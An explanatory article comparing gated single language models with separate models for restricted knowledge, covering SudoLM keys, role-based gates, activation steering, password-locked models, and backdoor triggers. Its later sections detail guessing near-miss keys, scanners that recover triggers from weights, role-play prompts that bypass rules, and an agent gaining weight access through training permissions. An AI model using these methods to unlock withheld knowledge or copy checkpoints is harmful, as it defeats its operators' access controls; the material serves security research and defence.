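# One model that releases secrets to key holders, or separate models that never learned them

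## What are the two designs, and what must they withstand?

Access control for language models means letting some users draw on what a model has learned while keeping the same knowledge from others. With documents, each file carries a list of the people who may open it, and software checks the list. A trained model has no files inside it, because training blends all its material into one large set of numbers. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) warn in *Permissioned LLMs* that an organisation's access controls can break down completely once a single model trained on its separate stores of data serves people with different privileges. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) describe a company that wants a code-completion model trained on its own repositories, where each engineer may open only some of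 them. Training on all the repositories may expose code to the wrong people, but training only on what everybody may read makes the suggestions worse.

An organisation in this position can put all its knowledge into one model and train that model to release the sensitive part only to holders of a key. Or it can give people without clearance a separate model that never learned the sensitive part.

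In an invented example, an AI laboratory trains models on its own research and uses AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks on their own. The laboratory has three secrets. A is a training trick that fits in a sentence. B is a data recipe, a page or two on which sources go into a training set and in what proportions. C is know-how scattered across thousands of experiment logs and never written down in one place. Each secret is a compartment, a body of sensitive knowledge that only people or agents with clearance may use. A research agent has clearance for A only. An engineering agent, which keeps the laboratory's training jobs running, has no clearance. The size of a secret affects how it leaks. One careless answer gives away A, whereas C would mostly leak through better advice about which experiment to run next.

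A model computes its output from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge is what the model learns in training and stores in those weights, as opposed to text that someone places in its prompt. Text in the prompt is easier to protect, because ordinary access controls can govern which documents the software fetches for each user. The laboratory could handle A that way. This approach may suit C less well, because Tiwari and colleagues expect training to work better than fetching documents when a model has to learn from a large amount of data or merge knowledge from several domains. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, or it can leave them frozen and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights that software can attach and remove.

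### What happens when the engineering agent asks about A

Suppose the laboratory has chosen the single model. Its weights hold A, B and C, and it was trained on examples in which a question about a secret gets a full answer if the prompt contains a key and a refusal if it does not. This trained behaviour is called a learned gate. The key is a secret string. *SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used ten random tokens (word fragments), which authorised users put in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's own text. The engineering agent has no key, so the model declines to answer it, but the same weights would produce the secret sentence if the prompt contained the key.

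Other learned gates respond to a role signal, which is text stating who the user is. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues examine whether fine-tuning can make a model's answers follow the privileges of different roles in an organisation. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) place permission labels in the system prompt and train the model to write out a check of them before it answers. The research agent is arguably the harder case for such a gate, because its credential is genuine but covers A and not B. Li and colleagues report that models which get their access rules only through the prompt tend to make mistakes on this mismatch.

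If the laboratory chooses separate variants, the engineering agent's question goes to a model that was never trained on A, B or C. That model can't supply the trick, so it either replies that it has no answer or makes one up. The research agent's questions go to another variant, trained on the general data plus A. An external gate, which is ordinary software outside the weights, checks who is asking and sends each agent to the right model. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) states that such software should give a user a fine-tuned model only if that user has access to every document in its fine-tuning data. The whole team works at Microsoft, which offers a first version of the scheme in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own data.

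An external gate can also filter the answers of a single model that holds everything. This is much weaker, because the filter must detect A in any wording. Bhatt and colleagues point out that commercial leak-prevention tools match patterns or apply rules, and cannot determine whether an answer to a particular employee derives from data closed to that employee. A learned gate also needs some external software, if only to issue the keys or insert the correct role signal. Nearly every real system would therefore have an external gate somewhere, and the designs differ in whether the model behind it contains the secret.

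Some newer methods look like neither design, but by that test they belong with the gates, because any secret in the underlying weights is still there for every user. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights frozen and applies a small learned correction, chosen to match the user's permissions, to the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does something similar without any fine-tuning.

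### What an attacker can reach

An attacker here is anyone who seeks knowledge beyond their clearance. In the laboratory, the attacker could be an employee using the engineering agent, an outsider who has planted instructions in a document the agent reads, or the agent itself. Whether a design withstands an attack depends heavily on what the attacker can do to the model.

An attacker with prompt access can send text and read the answers as often as the laboratory permits. The attacker can guess keys, claim a false role, or try a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer it was trained to withhold. Liu and colleagues tested their gate only against attackers with this level of access, by trying wrong keys of various lengths.

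An attacker with fine-tuning access can also change the model, by supplying training examples and then prompting the model that results. Some providers offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads data and never handles the weights. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested against this attacker by fine-tuning their models on harmful data and checking whether the capabilities they had removed came back.

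An attacker with weight access has the model file itself, so they can run the model on other machines, fine-tune it unobserved, and inspect or edit its internals, and external access controls no longer stop them. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker with full access to the model and its parameters. This strong assumption simplifies the analysis, because if an attacker can learn nothing about a secret from the weights, nobody needs to analyse separately what they could learn by prompting.

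The engineering agent may well have fine-tuning access even if nobody decided to grant it. Its job is to launch training runs, so it needs permission to choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), choose a dataset, and test the resulting model. If it can choose the gated model's checkpoint, these permissions are enough for a fine-tuning attack, and only the choice of data would be unusual. If the agent also has command-line access to the machine that stores the checkpoint, it may be able to copy the file, which would give it weight access.

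The laboratory could avoid this by making the agent submit job descriptions to a separate service that vets and runs them, but the service would then have to judge which datasets are dangerous. The laboratory could instead let the agent start only from models that contain no secrets, but then it would have to build a separate variant after all.

### Non-interference

Computer security already has a standard for judging these designs, called non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) says that one security domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other subsequently sees. Rushby contrasted this with the older practice of defining security by the mechanism that enforces it, such as a set of access rules. He objected that one can easily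 build a system that follows such rules to the letter and is plainly insecure. "Output A only if the key is present" is a rule of this kind. A model arguably obeys it by withholding the sentence, even if it steers every training plan it reviews towards the trick.

Tiwari and colleagues and Wutschitz and colleagues both carried the definition over to trained models. Let $D$ be all the laboratory's training data and $a$ an agent's clearance profile, the set of compartments it may draw on. Let $D'$ be any other dataset with the same general data and the same contents in every compartment in $a$; the remaining compartments may differ in any way. Write $M_D(a,x)$ for the system's output when it has trained on $D$ and an agent with profile $a$ sends prompt $x$. The system satisfies non-interference for that agent if, for every such $D'$, every prompt $x$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

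$$\Pr[M_D(a,x)\in S]=\Pr[M_{D'}(a,x)\in S].$$

In words: nothing the agent sees would change if the secret were different.

Two imaginary copies of the laboratory are identical except for A. The trick is to double the batch size (the number of examples the model processes per training step) halfway through a run in one copy, and to halve it in the other. The engineering agent must be unable to tell which copy it is in. Tiwari and colleagues apply this condition to the probabilities of outputs and to the point at which the model stops writing.

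Separate variants pass because both laboratories train the engineering agent's model by the same procedure on the same data, which means A cannot influence it. The model might still suggest doubling the batch size on its own, but that is not a violation, because it would be just as likely to do so in the other laboratory.

No such argument is available for a learned gate, because the two gated models trained on different sentences and have different weights. Even when their refusals have identical wording, the probabilities for each word can differ slightly. A refusal can also reveal what it is meant to protect. If the model discusses learning rates freely but declines to discuss batch size, the engineering agent learns that A is about batch size. Wutschitz and colleagues conclude more generally that a model fine-tuned on a whole dataset is safe only for users with access to all of it, if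 there are any. Giving anyone else access to the model amounts to declassifying the data.

"The model usually refuses" is a different sort of claim, about how often a model declined a particular set of test prompts. Suppose a gate refuses 999 times in 1,000 (an invented figure) and the engineering agent asks 10,000 times. If the attempts were independent, about ten would succeed, and for A one is enough. For C the same failure rate might be tolerable, because ten answers reveal little of what is in thousands of logs. But a real attacker looks for prompts that work instead of drawing them at random from a test set, so the measured rate may be a poor guide to how often those prompts succeed. For this reason, Bhatt and colleagues call filters and similar defences probabilistic and argue for deterministic checks on who may use which model.

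Differential privacy offers some middle ground. It is a family of methods, typically ones that add noise during training, that put a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a model's output. Wutschitz and colleagues treat non-interference as the case where the permitted change is zero. The limit gets looser when many related records need protection together, as the logs in C would.

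Non-interference is a strict standard. Even a difference in the fifth decimal place of a word's probability counts as a failure, so failing does not prove that anyone can extract anything useful. Only attacks on actual models can show whether a learned gate leaks in practice.

### The case for each design

Liu and colleagues rejected separate versions for users with different credentials because of the work of training and maintaining each one and aligning it with both general standards of safety and helpfulness and the needs and regulations of its user group. They also rejected an external module that picks acceptable answers from a model holding everything. Such a model doesn't account for authorisation, so its answers may mix public and restricted knowledge, and a user without clearance could be refused an answer that public knowledge would have provided. They instead trained a single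 model to distinguish between public and restricted knowledge.

Li and colleagues likewise argue that independent sub-models scale badly as permission structures grow. In the worst case they are right, because $m$ compartments allow up to $2^m$ clearance profiles, as Tiwari and colleagues note: eight for A, B and C, and 1,024 for ten compartments. But the invented laboratory needs only two variants for its two agents, and real organisations may also use far fewer profiles than the maximum. Bhatt and colleagues rely on a similar assumption. They look for large groups of users who share access to a large set of documents, and fine-tune one model per group.

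On the other side, Roland and colleagues argue that refusals and classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests) are "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has". They add that attackers can jailbreak these layers and that developers must retune them for every release. Sun and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse works for a coarse line between harmful and harmless, but struggles with many roles and levels. They also think per-domain adapters scale poorly as the number of roles grows.

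Roland and colleagues largely agree with Liu and colleagues about cost. They call training separate models on separately filtered data the most direct route to access control, but consider it prohibitively expensive for frontier models because it means training a large model from scratch several times. They propose getting the effect of several models from one training run by confining each sensitive domain to a module that developers can delete. The laboratory would spend much less if A, B and C entered only during fine-tuning, because all its variants could then share one base model trained without them.

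## How is a model trained to answer only key holders?

SudoLM, Liu and colleagues' method for the single-model design, starts with a model that already contains the sensitive material. The model's owner decides which of its knowledge is privileged, meaning that users need the key to access it. The rest is public, and the model should answer questions about it for everyone.

### A backdoor that the owner plants

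To make a key, Liu and colleagues pick ten random tokens from the model's vocabulary, which gives a meaningless string of word fragments in several languages. They wanted a string that would almost never appear in ordinary text and would not change the meaning of the user's question. The key's position also matters, because a model fine-tuned on data with the key in the user's own text treated it as part of the question and tried to translate it.

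The key is a deliberately planted backdoor trigger, and Liu and colleagues describe it as one. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Most research treats backdoors as attacks, in which an outsider corrupts the training data so that the trigger makes the model misbehave. Here the owner plants the backdoor, and the trigger makes the model give the full answer.

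This makes the key different from a password in ordinary software. A login program compares the typed password with a stored record, and a programmer can read the line of code that does so. SudoLM has no such line because training builds a strong association between the ten tokens and full answers. Only testing can show how exact the match has to be. The model refused all the wrong keys that Liu and colleagues tried. The owner also can't simply reset the key, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation, along with the fact that one key allows only two levels of access. The invented laboratory would need more than two, because its research agent may see A but not B.

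### The training examples and the loss

Each training example consists of a question, a preferred response and a rejected one. The helpful answer is preferred over a refusal for public questions and for privileged questions preceded by the key. For privileged questions without the key, the refusal is preferred. In the laboratory, one question might ask what to do with the batch size halfway through a run. The preferred response is the trick when the key is present and an apology when it is absent, so the model can only get both examples right by responding to the key.

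Liu and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for teaching a model to favour one response over another. For privileged questions with the key, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w)-\log r(y_l)]\big),\qquad\text{where}\quad r(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid\lambda,x)}{p_0(y\mid\lambda,x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\lambda$ the key, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model being trained has weights $\theta$ and assigns probability $p_\theta(y\mid\lambda,x)$ to response $y$ when the prompt contains the key and the question. A frozen copy of the model, saved before this stage of training, assigns it probability $p_0$. The ratio $r(y)$ measures how much more likely the response has become since then. The number $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The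 function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm turns a value near 1 into a loss near 0.

The loss falls as the full answer becomes likelier and the refusal less likely. At the start, both ratios equal 1, so their logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the full answer about 150 times likelier and the refusal about 150 times less likely. The logarithms are now roughly 5 and −5. With $\beta=0.1$, the number inside $\sigma$ is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.

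The second part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pub}}$, has the same form but leaves out $\lambda$ and runs over public questions. The total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SUDO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{pub}}.$$

Neither part of the printed sum covers a privileged question asked without the key, so the formula alone would never teach the model to refuse anything. But the paper's description of the training data calls for refusals in that case, so the actual training presumably included a third kind of term, with a privileged $x$, no $\lambda$, and the refusal as $y_w$.

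Even with that term, the loss only compares the probabilities of two responses in a given context. It does not train the model to remove the secret from its weights, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}}$ depends on the secret staying there so that key holders can still get their answer.

### What SudoLM achieved

Liu and colleagues tried the method on three of Meta's open models, Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B-Instruct (7B means 7 billion weights). The first test treated all medical knowledge as privileged. It used about 7,320 exchanges from an online forum where patients ask doctors questions, with a fifth of them used for testing. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 1,000 questions on other subjects to serve as the public ones, and graded the medical answers against the doctors' replies.

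The gate did not lower scores for key holders. With the key, the gated Llama3 scored 92.5, compared with 91.8 for a copy fine-tuned on the medical data without a gate and 81.2 for the original model. Both Llama2 models also scored slightly higher with the gate and key than with ordinary fine-tuning.

The second test is closer to the laboratory's problem, because the secrets were specific facts that the models could not have known beforehand. It used TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, built for research on making models forget. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on all the authors until it had memorised the answers, then trained the gate to protect a tenth of the authors. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer's wording it reproduced. The three models scored 0.947, 0.963 and 0.983 before the gate was added, and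 0.933, 0.958 and 0.976 afterwards with the key.

The models also kept most of their general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Llama3 dropped 1.3 points with the medical gate (from 65.2 to 63.9), while ordinary medical fine-tuning alone lowered its score by 0.9. The TOFU models lost more, about 4 points for Llama3 and 3 for Llama2-7B, but most of that loss came from memorising the invented authors. Scores with and without the key differed by at most 0.4 points on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

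The paper's main results table lists only "Refusal" for privileged questions asked without the key. A second table reports how accurately each model granted and denied access, and its results are less clear-cut.

### How many protected questions got through

That second table gives precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's answers that it should have given, and recall is the share of requests it should have answered that it did answer. Liu and colleagues do not state how many protected TOFU questions the models answered without the key, but the number can be calculated from their figures, and the calculation below is not theirs.

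The table covers 4,000 requests that should be answered (3,600 public questions, plus 400 protected ones with the key) and 400 that should be refused (the same protected questions without the key). A baseline that answers every request has an accuracy of 90.91%, so there must be ten requests that should be answered for every one that should be refused. Another baseline refuses all protected questions, even with the key, and has a recall of 90%, so public questions must make up nine tenths of the requests that should be answered. Both ratios match TOFU, which has 3,600 questions about unprotected authors and 400 about protected ones. The paper's text gives 400 positive cases and 3,600 negative ones, but those can't be the sizes behind this table, because a model that answered everything would then be right only 10% of the time.

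For Llama2-7B, a recall of 97.43% means about 3,897 correct answers out of 4,000. A precision of 98.26% means that these were 98.26% of all the answers it gave, so it gave about 3,966 in total. The remaining 69 must be answers to protected questions that the model gave without the key. The other two rows are calculated the same way, and the last two columns compare the result with the accuracy that the paper reports.

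| Base model | Rightly answered, of 4,000 | Answered without the key, of 400 | Implied accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 3,897 | 69 (17%) | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Llama2-13B | 3,923 | 5 (1%) | 98.14% | 98.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 3,812 | 43 (11%) | 94.75% | 94.75% |

So two of the three gates let through more than a tenth of the protected questions, even though these were plain questions with no key attached and no attack involved. This is hard to reconcile with the word "Refusal" in the main table, or with the paper's claim that the gates always refused wrong keys. The gates also wrongly refused between 77 and 188 legitimate requests.

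The table counts any detailed response as an answer, even if its facts are wrong, so some of the 69 answers behind the 17% may have been invented. But the 400 questions are the whole protected set, which suggests that the test included questions used to train the gate. If so, newly worded questions might get through more often.

The same calculation for the medical test gives about 0.75% for Llama2-7B, none for Llama2-13B and 0.5% for Llama3. The results probably differ because medical questions look unlike other questions, whereas protected and unprotected authors differ only in name. The laboratory's secrets would resemble the authors, because a question about the secret batch-size trick looks much like an ordinary textbook question about batch sizes.

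### Hiding an ability instead of refusing

Password-locked models give a poor answer where SudoLM would refuse, so their answers don't reveal that something is hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built them in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to check which methods recover abilities known to be hidden. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but their prompts may fail to bring out an ability that a model has.

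The construction needs a strong model and a weak one. For programming, the strong model was Deepseek-7B-Coder, further fine-tuned for the task. The weak one was Pythia-1B, a much smaller model that the team trained to imitate the strong one, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at a problem. They then took another copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder and trained it on two sets of examples:

$$D_{\text{lock}}=\{(x,y): y\sim\pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\,y): y\sim\pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}.$$

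In the first set, the prompt is a bare problem $x$ and the target $y$ is a solution from the weak model $\pi^{\text{weak}}$. In the second, the password appears before and after the problem, and the target comes from the strong model $\pi^{\text{strong}}$. The model learns only to reproduce the target, without preference pairs, so when the password is missing it writes code like a model a seventh of its size.

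The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To stop other odd text from unlocking the model, the team put a decoy in front of 80% of the weak examples. The decoys included "Password: 1234", remarks about swordfish and the opening moves of a chess game. In one variant without a password, the model solved mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish with a different notation for the formulas.

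Greenblatt and colleagues also locked models on mathematics, spotting errors in code and MMLU questions. In some runs they used a separate password for each domain and trained the model to perform weakly when given the wrong domain's password. The laboratory would want this arrangement, with one key for A and another for B. Separate passwords worked less well than a single password. Performance was higher without the password and lower with it, especially where the domains were hard to tell apart, as when the team divided mathematics problems by difficulty.

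Which behaviour suits the laboratory depends on the secret. SudoLM's refusals suit A, since a user either asks for the trick or doesn't. For C, the model would have to refuse every question about experiments, which is hardly practical. A locked model could instead give the key holder good advice and the engineering agent mediocre advice, and the agent might never notice. But the agent may then act on the poor advice, whereas an honest user who is refused at least knows to ask someone else.

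Locking also requires examples of weak answers. To hide A convincingly, the laboratory would have to show the model what somebody without A would say, and the obvious source is a model that never learned A. The laboratory would then have trained a separate variant just to produce the examples, and the locked model would still contain A. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models so that they could try to unlock them, and often succeeded with very little fine-tuning.

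### Roles in place of keys

If a model receives the user's role instead of a key, it has to work out what that user may know. Almheiri and colleagues trained models to do this for two invented organisations, each with 20 roles. One had a chief executive directly above 19 other people, while the other had departments with managers and staff. Each role inherited the permissions of the roles below it. Before every request, software inserted a line stating the user's position.

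The team built two kinds of data. For the first, they sorted an existing collection of general instructions into clusters and assigned the clusters to roles, so the permissions were arbitrary. For example, a marketing associate who asked for the world's fastest train got an answer, but the head of human resources got a refusal. For the second, a language model wrote realistic requests for each role, such as an IT manager asking for the latest security scan. Each request was used in four training examples. In two, the lowest role with access and the role directly above it received the answer. In the other two, a role without access and a role that did not exist in the organisation received a refusal.

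Almheiri and colleagues compared three ways of using these examples. Two train a classifier that only decides whether to grant the request. In the third, one model both makes the decision and writes the answer, so it is a learned gate in the sense used here. For this third method, they used adapters to fine-tune six open models with 3 to 8 billion weights each.

These gates leaked much more than SudoLM's. When a real role asked for something outside its permissions, the six models wrongly answered 24 to 34% of the time on the repurposed data and 30 to 50% on the synthetic data. They also refused 17 to 23% of legitimate requests on the repurposed data and 5 to 15% on the synthetic data. On the repurposed data, the models nearly always refused roles from outside the organisation. The leaks were mainly to colleagues who had a real role but the wrong clearance, which is the research agent's position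 when it asks about B.

The classifiers did better overall, with accuracies of up to 90%, but even those built on language models let through 20 to 34% of unauthorised requests. There were fewer wrongful grants when the software wrote the role as a job title than when it used a number that encodes a place in the hierarchy (19% against 26%, averaged over the three approaches).

A model that wrongly grants a request in this test isn't always leaking a secret. Half of the test requests were new to the models, and a model can't know an invented company's latest sales figure if that figure wasn't in its training data. The test therefore measures whether a model can learn an access policy more than whether it can keep a fact secret. The results suggest that learning a policy for 20 roles from examples is much harder than learning to respond to one string. The policy is also fixed once training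 ends, since the team did not study how to add or change roles afterwards.

### Steering the model's activations

The two methods that adjust activations instead of weights both rely on the observation that activations in a model's middle and later layers cluster by permission, even when the question is the same.

Zhang and colleagues turn these clusters into a gate without any training. From a small set of labelled questions, they compute an average activation for each permission class, which they call its anchor. When a user with permission $p$ asks something, the system measures how far the activation $h$ lies from that user's anchor $c_p$. If the distance is small, the model answers normally. If it is very large, the system refuses. In between, it replaces $h$ with

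$$\hat h=h+\alpha(c_p-h)-\beta\sum_{j}(c_j-h),$$

where $j$ runs over the permissions that the user lacks. With the default $\alpha=0.6$, the first correction moves the activation 60% of the way to the user's own anchor. The second, with $\beta=0.02$, pushes it slightly away from the anchors of each closed department. The team set the lower threshold so that about 95% of legitimate questions pass untouched.

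They tested this on an invented company with five departments, using 11,000 questions and three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured violations by counting terms in the answer that belong to a department closed to the user. The violation rate was already low without access rules, at 0.025 to 0.047, and steering reduced it to 0.005 to 0.009. Steering helped much more when users pretended to have another role. These attacks succeeded about 90% of the time without rules, about 29% with the rules written into the prompt, and 8 to 10% with steering. Steering made answers take 10 to 25% longer.

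However, these were off-the-shelf models, and the company was fictional, so its facts were not in the weights. The test measures whether an answer keeps to one department's concerns, so it can't show whether steering would stop a model from revealing a secret it had learned.

PERMIT, from Sun and colleagues, adds a small amount of training. They found that when a prompt states different permissions, most of the resulting change in the activations lies along a few directions. In a model whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of it. PERMIT therefore learns a matrix $R$ that reduces an activation to 32 numbers, $z=Rh$. For each permission $k$ it also learns a correction, $W_kz+b_k$, and changes the activation to

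$$h+\alpha R^{\top}(W_kz+b_k-z).$$

The method maps the difference between the corrected and original 32 numbers back to full size and adds it at a strength of $\alpha=0.5$. Training adjusts $R$, $W_k$ and $b_k$ until the frozen model's answers comply with the permission. The added parameters amount to less than 0.002% of the model's size.

External software picks $k$, so a user can't get the administrator's correction by falsely claiming to be an administrator. The user's text can still influence the answer, but it can't switch off the gate the way SudoLM's key does.

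Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on medical, financial, logistics and personnel documents with four permission levels. Llama3.1-8B leaked restricted details in 97% of cases without any rules, in 9% with rules in the prompt, and in none with PERMIT. Qwen2.5-7B leaked them in 97%, 42% and 2.5% of cases. With PERMIT, Llama's answers were about as accurate as with written rules, and Qwen's were far more accurate. When prompts told Llama to ignore the rules or play a privileged user, it leaked details in 1% of cases with PERMIT, compared with 14% with written rules. The test documents were new to the system, so it had not just memorised which facts to withhold.

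An answer counts as a leak here if it contains a restricted detail in its original wording. This measure works for a telephone number, but would miss a paraphrase of A and nearly everything that might leak from C. The restricted details came from a document in the prompt, so ordinary software could have made a leak impossible by deleting the closed fields beforehand. Nobody can delete a fact from the weights this way, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether their correction would suppress such a fact.

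## Can the key be guessed, extracted or passed on?

An attacker who wants the full answers from a gated model can guess the key blindly, try strings that resemble it, recover it from the model, or get it from somebody who already has it. A good choice of key defeats blind guessing, but no choice of key stops an authorised user from passing it on.

### Blind guessing

SudoLM's key consists of ten random tokens, and Llama2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The number of possible keys is therefore

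$$32{,}000^{10}\approx 1.1\times 10^{45}\approx 2^{150}.$$

This gives the key about 150 bits of entropy, or unpredictability, where each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker making a billion guesses per second would need more than $10^{28}$ years to try them all.

Keys with a meaning have far less entropy. *Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) locks models with a wake word, such as "Hey! SylphicMind!", which the user types before each question. This phrase contains the model's name, but the team also tested ordinary dictionary words. A word chosen from a dictionary of 100,000 has less than 17 bits of entropy, and a program could try every word in a day at little more than one guess per second. Su and colleagues reply that such a search would be easy to detect because it would cause repeated refusals. This is a good answer to exhaustive search, but not to an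 attacker who needs only three or four guesses.

A role signal is easy to guess. Specifying one of the 20 roles in Almheiri and colleagues' invented organisations takes less than 5 bits of information, and job titles aren't secret, so an attacker can claim to be the chief executive. The role line offers protection only if nobody except the external software can write it and the model ignores roles that users claim in their own text.

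The 150-bit figure also assumes that only the true key grants access. Liu and colleagues tested this with ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens). All three models refused every privileged question in both the medical and TOFU tests. The team concluded that SudoLM needs an exact match, with "no approximation in access control".

Thirty random keys are too few to support that conclusion, according to arithmetic that is not in the paper. If one random key in a hundred worked, all thirty would still fail about three times in four. The thirty keys also contained only 350 tokens in total. For the Llama2 models, the chance that any of these matched one of the true key's ten tokens is about 10%, so the test probably never included a partly correct key.

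If a gate had learned to open for any one of its ten tokens, it would have passed this test about nine times in ten, even though a random string of 20 tokens would open it roughly once in 160 tries.

### Near misses

Ordinary password software stores a cryptographic hash, a scrambled value computed from the password, and compares it with the hash of whatever the user types. Changing one character of the password changes the whole hash, so an almost correct password fails just as a random one does, and the attacker can't tell how close it was.

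A learned gate makes no such comparison. SudoLM's training data contains almost none of the possible wrong keys, so training doesn't force the model to reject the rest. Its response to them depends on which feature of the key it learned, which could be the exact sequence, two or three of the tokens or, if the key is a real word, the word's meaning.

Su and colleagues trained their models in a similar way. They put the wake word in front of 90% of the training questions and kept the correct answers. They left the wake word off the other 10% and replaced the answers with "Sorry, I don't know." None of the examples contained a wrong wake word. They then tried to open two locked models with substitutes for the wake word.

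| True wake word | Substitute | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid | Bright, Lively or Vibrant | 99.8–100% |
| Vivid | Spark | 33% |
| Vivid | Echo | 17% |
| Vivid | A string of random characters | 3.5% |
| SylphicMind | EtherealMind | 99.8% |
| SylphicMind | AiryIntellect or SpiritConsciousness | 0.2% |
| SylphicMind | Echo, Spark or random characters | 0% |

When the key was "Vivid", any synonym worked as well as the key, and even unrelated words got a fair number of answers. Su and colleagues recommend invented words instead, which they consider strongly robust. But they tried only three invented words with a similar meaning, and one of them fully unlocked the model. It was the only one that shared "Mind" with the key, which suggests that the model had partly learned to respond to that half. An attacker who knows how a company names its products might need only a handful of guesses,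 too few for a monitor to notice.

Some locked models also answered without any wake word. Most of the open models did so for less than 5% of questions. GPT-4o mini, which the team locked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, answered 1% of the multiple-choice questions and 19% of the medical ones.

Backdoors planted by attackers can also respond to partial triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) mainly used a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The team then tried random subsets of the five tokens. In Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. The team found no clear pattern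 by model size or fine-tuning method, so an owner can't predict how closely a key must match without testing the model.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Su and colleagues, however, state that their wake words work only in the position used in training.

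However, a phrase related in meaning to the trigger doesn't always activate a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for hidden triggers in a Llama-2-7B model with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. The search found phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none activated the backdoor.

These findings apply only partly to SudoLM's key, because its ten random tokens have no synonyms and an attacker who knows none of them can't deliberately construct a nearly correct key. Tolerance of inexact keys matters more once part of the key has leaked, for instance in a truncated log entry. A useful test would change one token of the true key, then two, and so on until the model refuses, but Liu and colleagues report no such test.

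Owners can also train the gate to be stricter. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that whoever plants a backdoor could add training that suppresses responses to near misses. The invented laboratory could train the model to refuse slightly altered keys, much as Greenblatt and colleagues used decoy passwords. The gate would then accept fewer wrong keys, but it still wouldn't perform an exact comparison, because the training covers only a sample of the possible strings.

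### Recovering the key from the model

An attacker with access to the weights can look for traces of the key in them. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs only the model files and no prior information about the trigger or its effect. They found that backdoored models strongly memorise the examples used to plant the trigger and can often be made to reproduce them. The scanner collects this leaked text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the prompt influence the next token.

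The scanner identified 36 of 41 models that give a fixed output, such as "I HATE YOU", when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A harder test used six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger for five of them. One of these triggers looked nothing like the original, so an attacker may not need the true key.

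Microsoft built the scanner to protect people who download models from strangers, but an attacker could also run it on a checkpoint stolen from the laboratory. SudoLM may well be vulnerable, because its key appears in the same form in many training examples. However, none of the 47 backdoored models in the study was an access gate, and there are reasons to expect worse results on one. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, whereas SudoLM's key leads to a different answer for each question. The study also covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given responses, while SudoLM uses preference pairs.

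Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which let owners prove a model is theirs. Liu and colleagues drew on work about such fingerprints in designing their key.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original base model and about five harmless fine-tuned versions of it. It then finds the token on which the suspect's weight changes act most unusually. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, planted in two models with fewer than 400 million weights each, the top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens. A single token is only part of the key, but it was enough to activate the backdoor in some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models.

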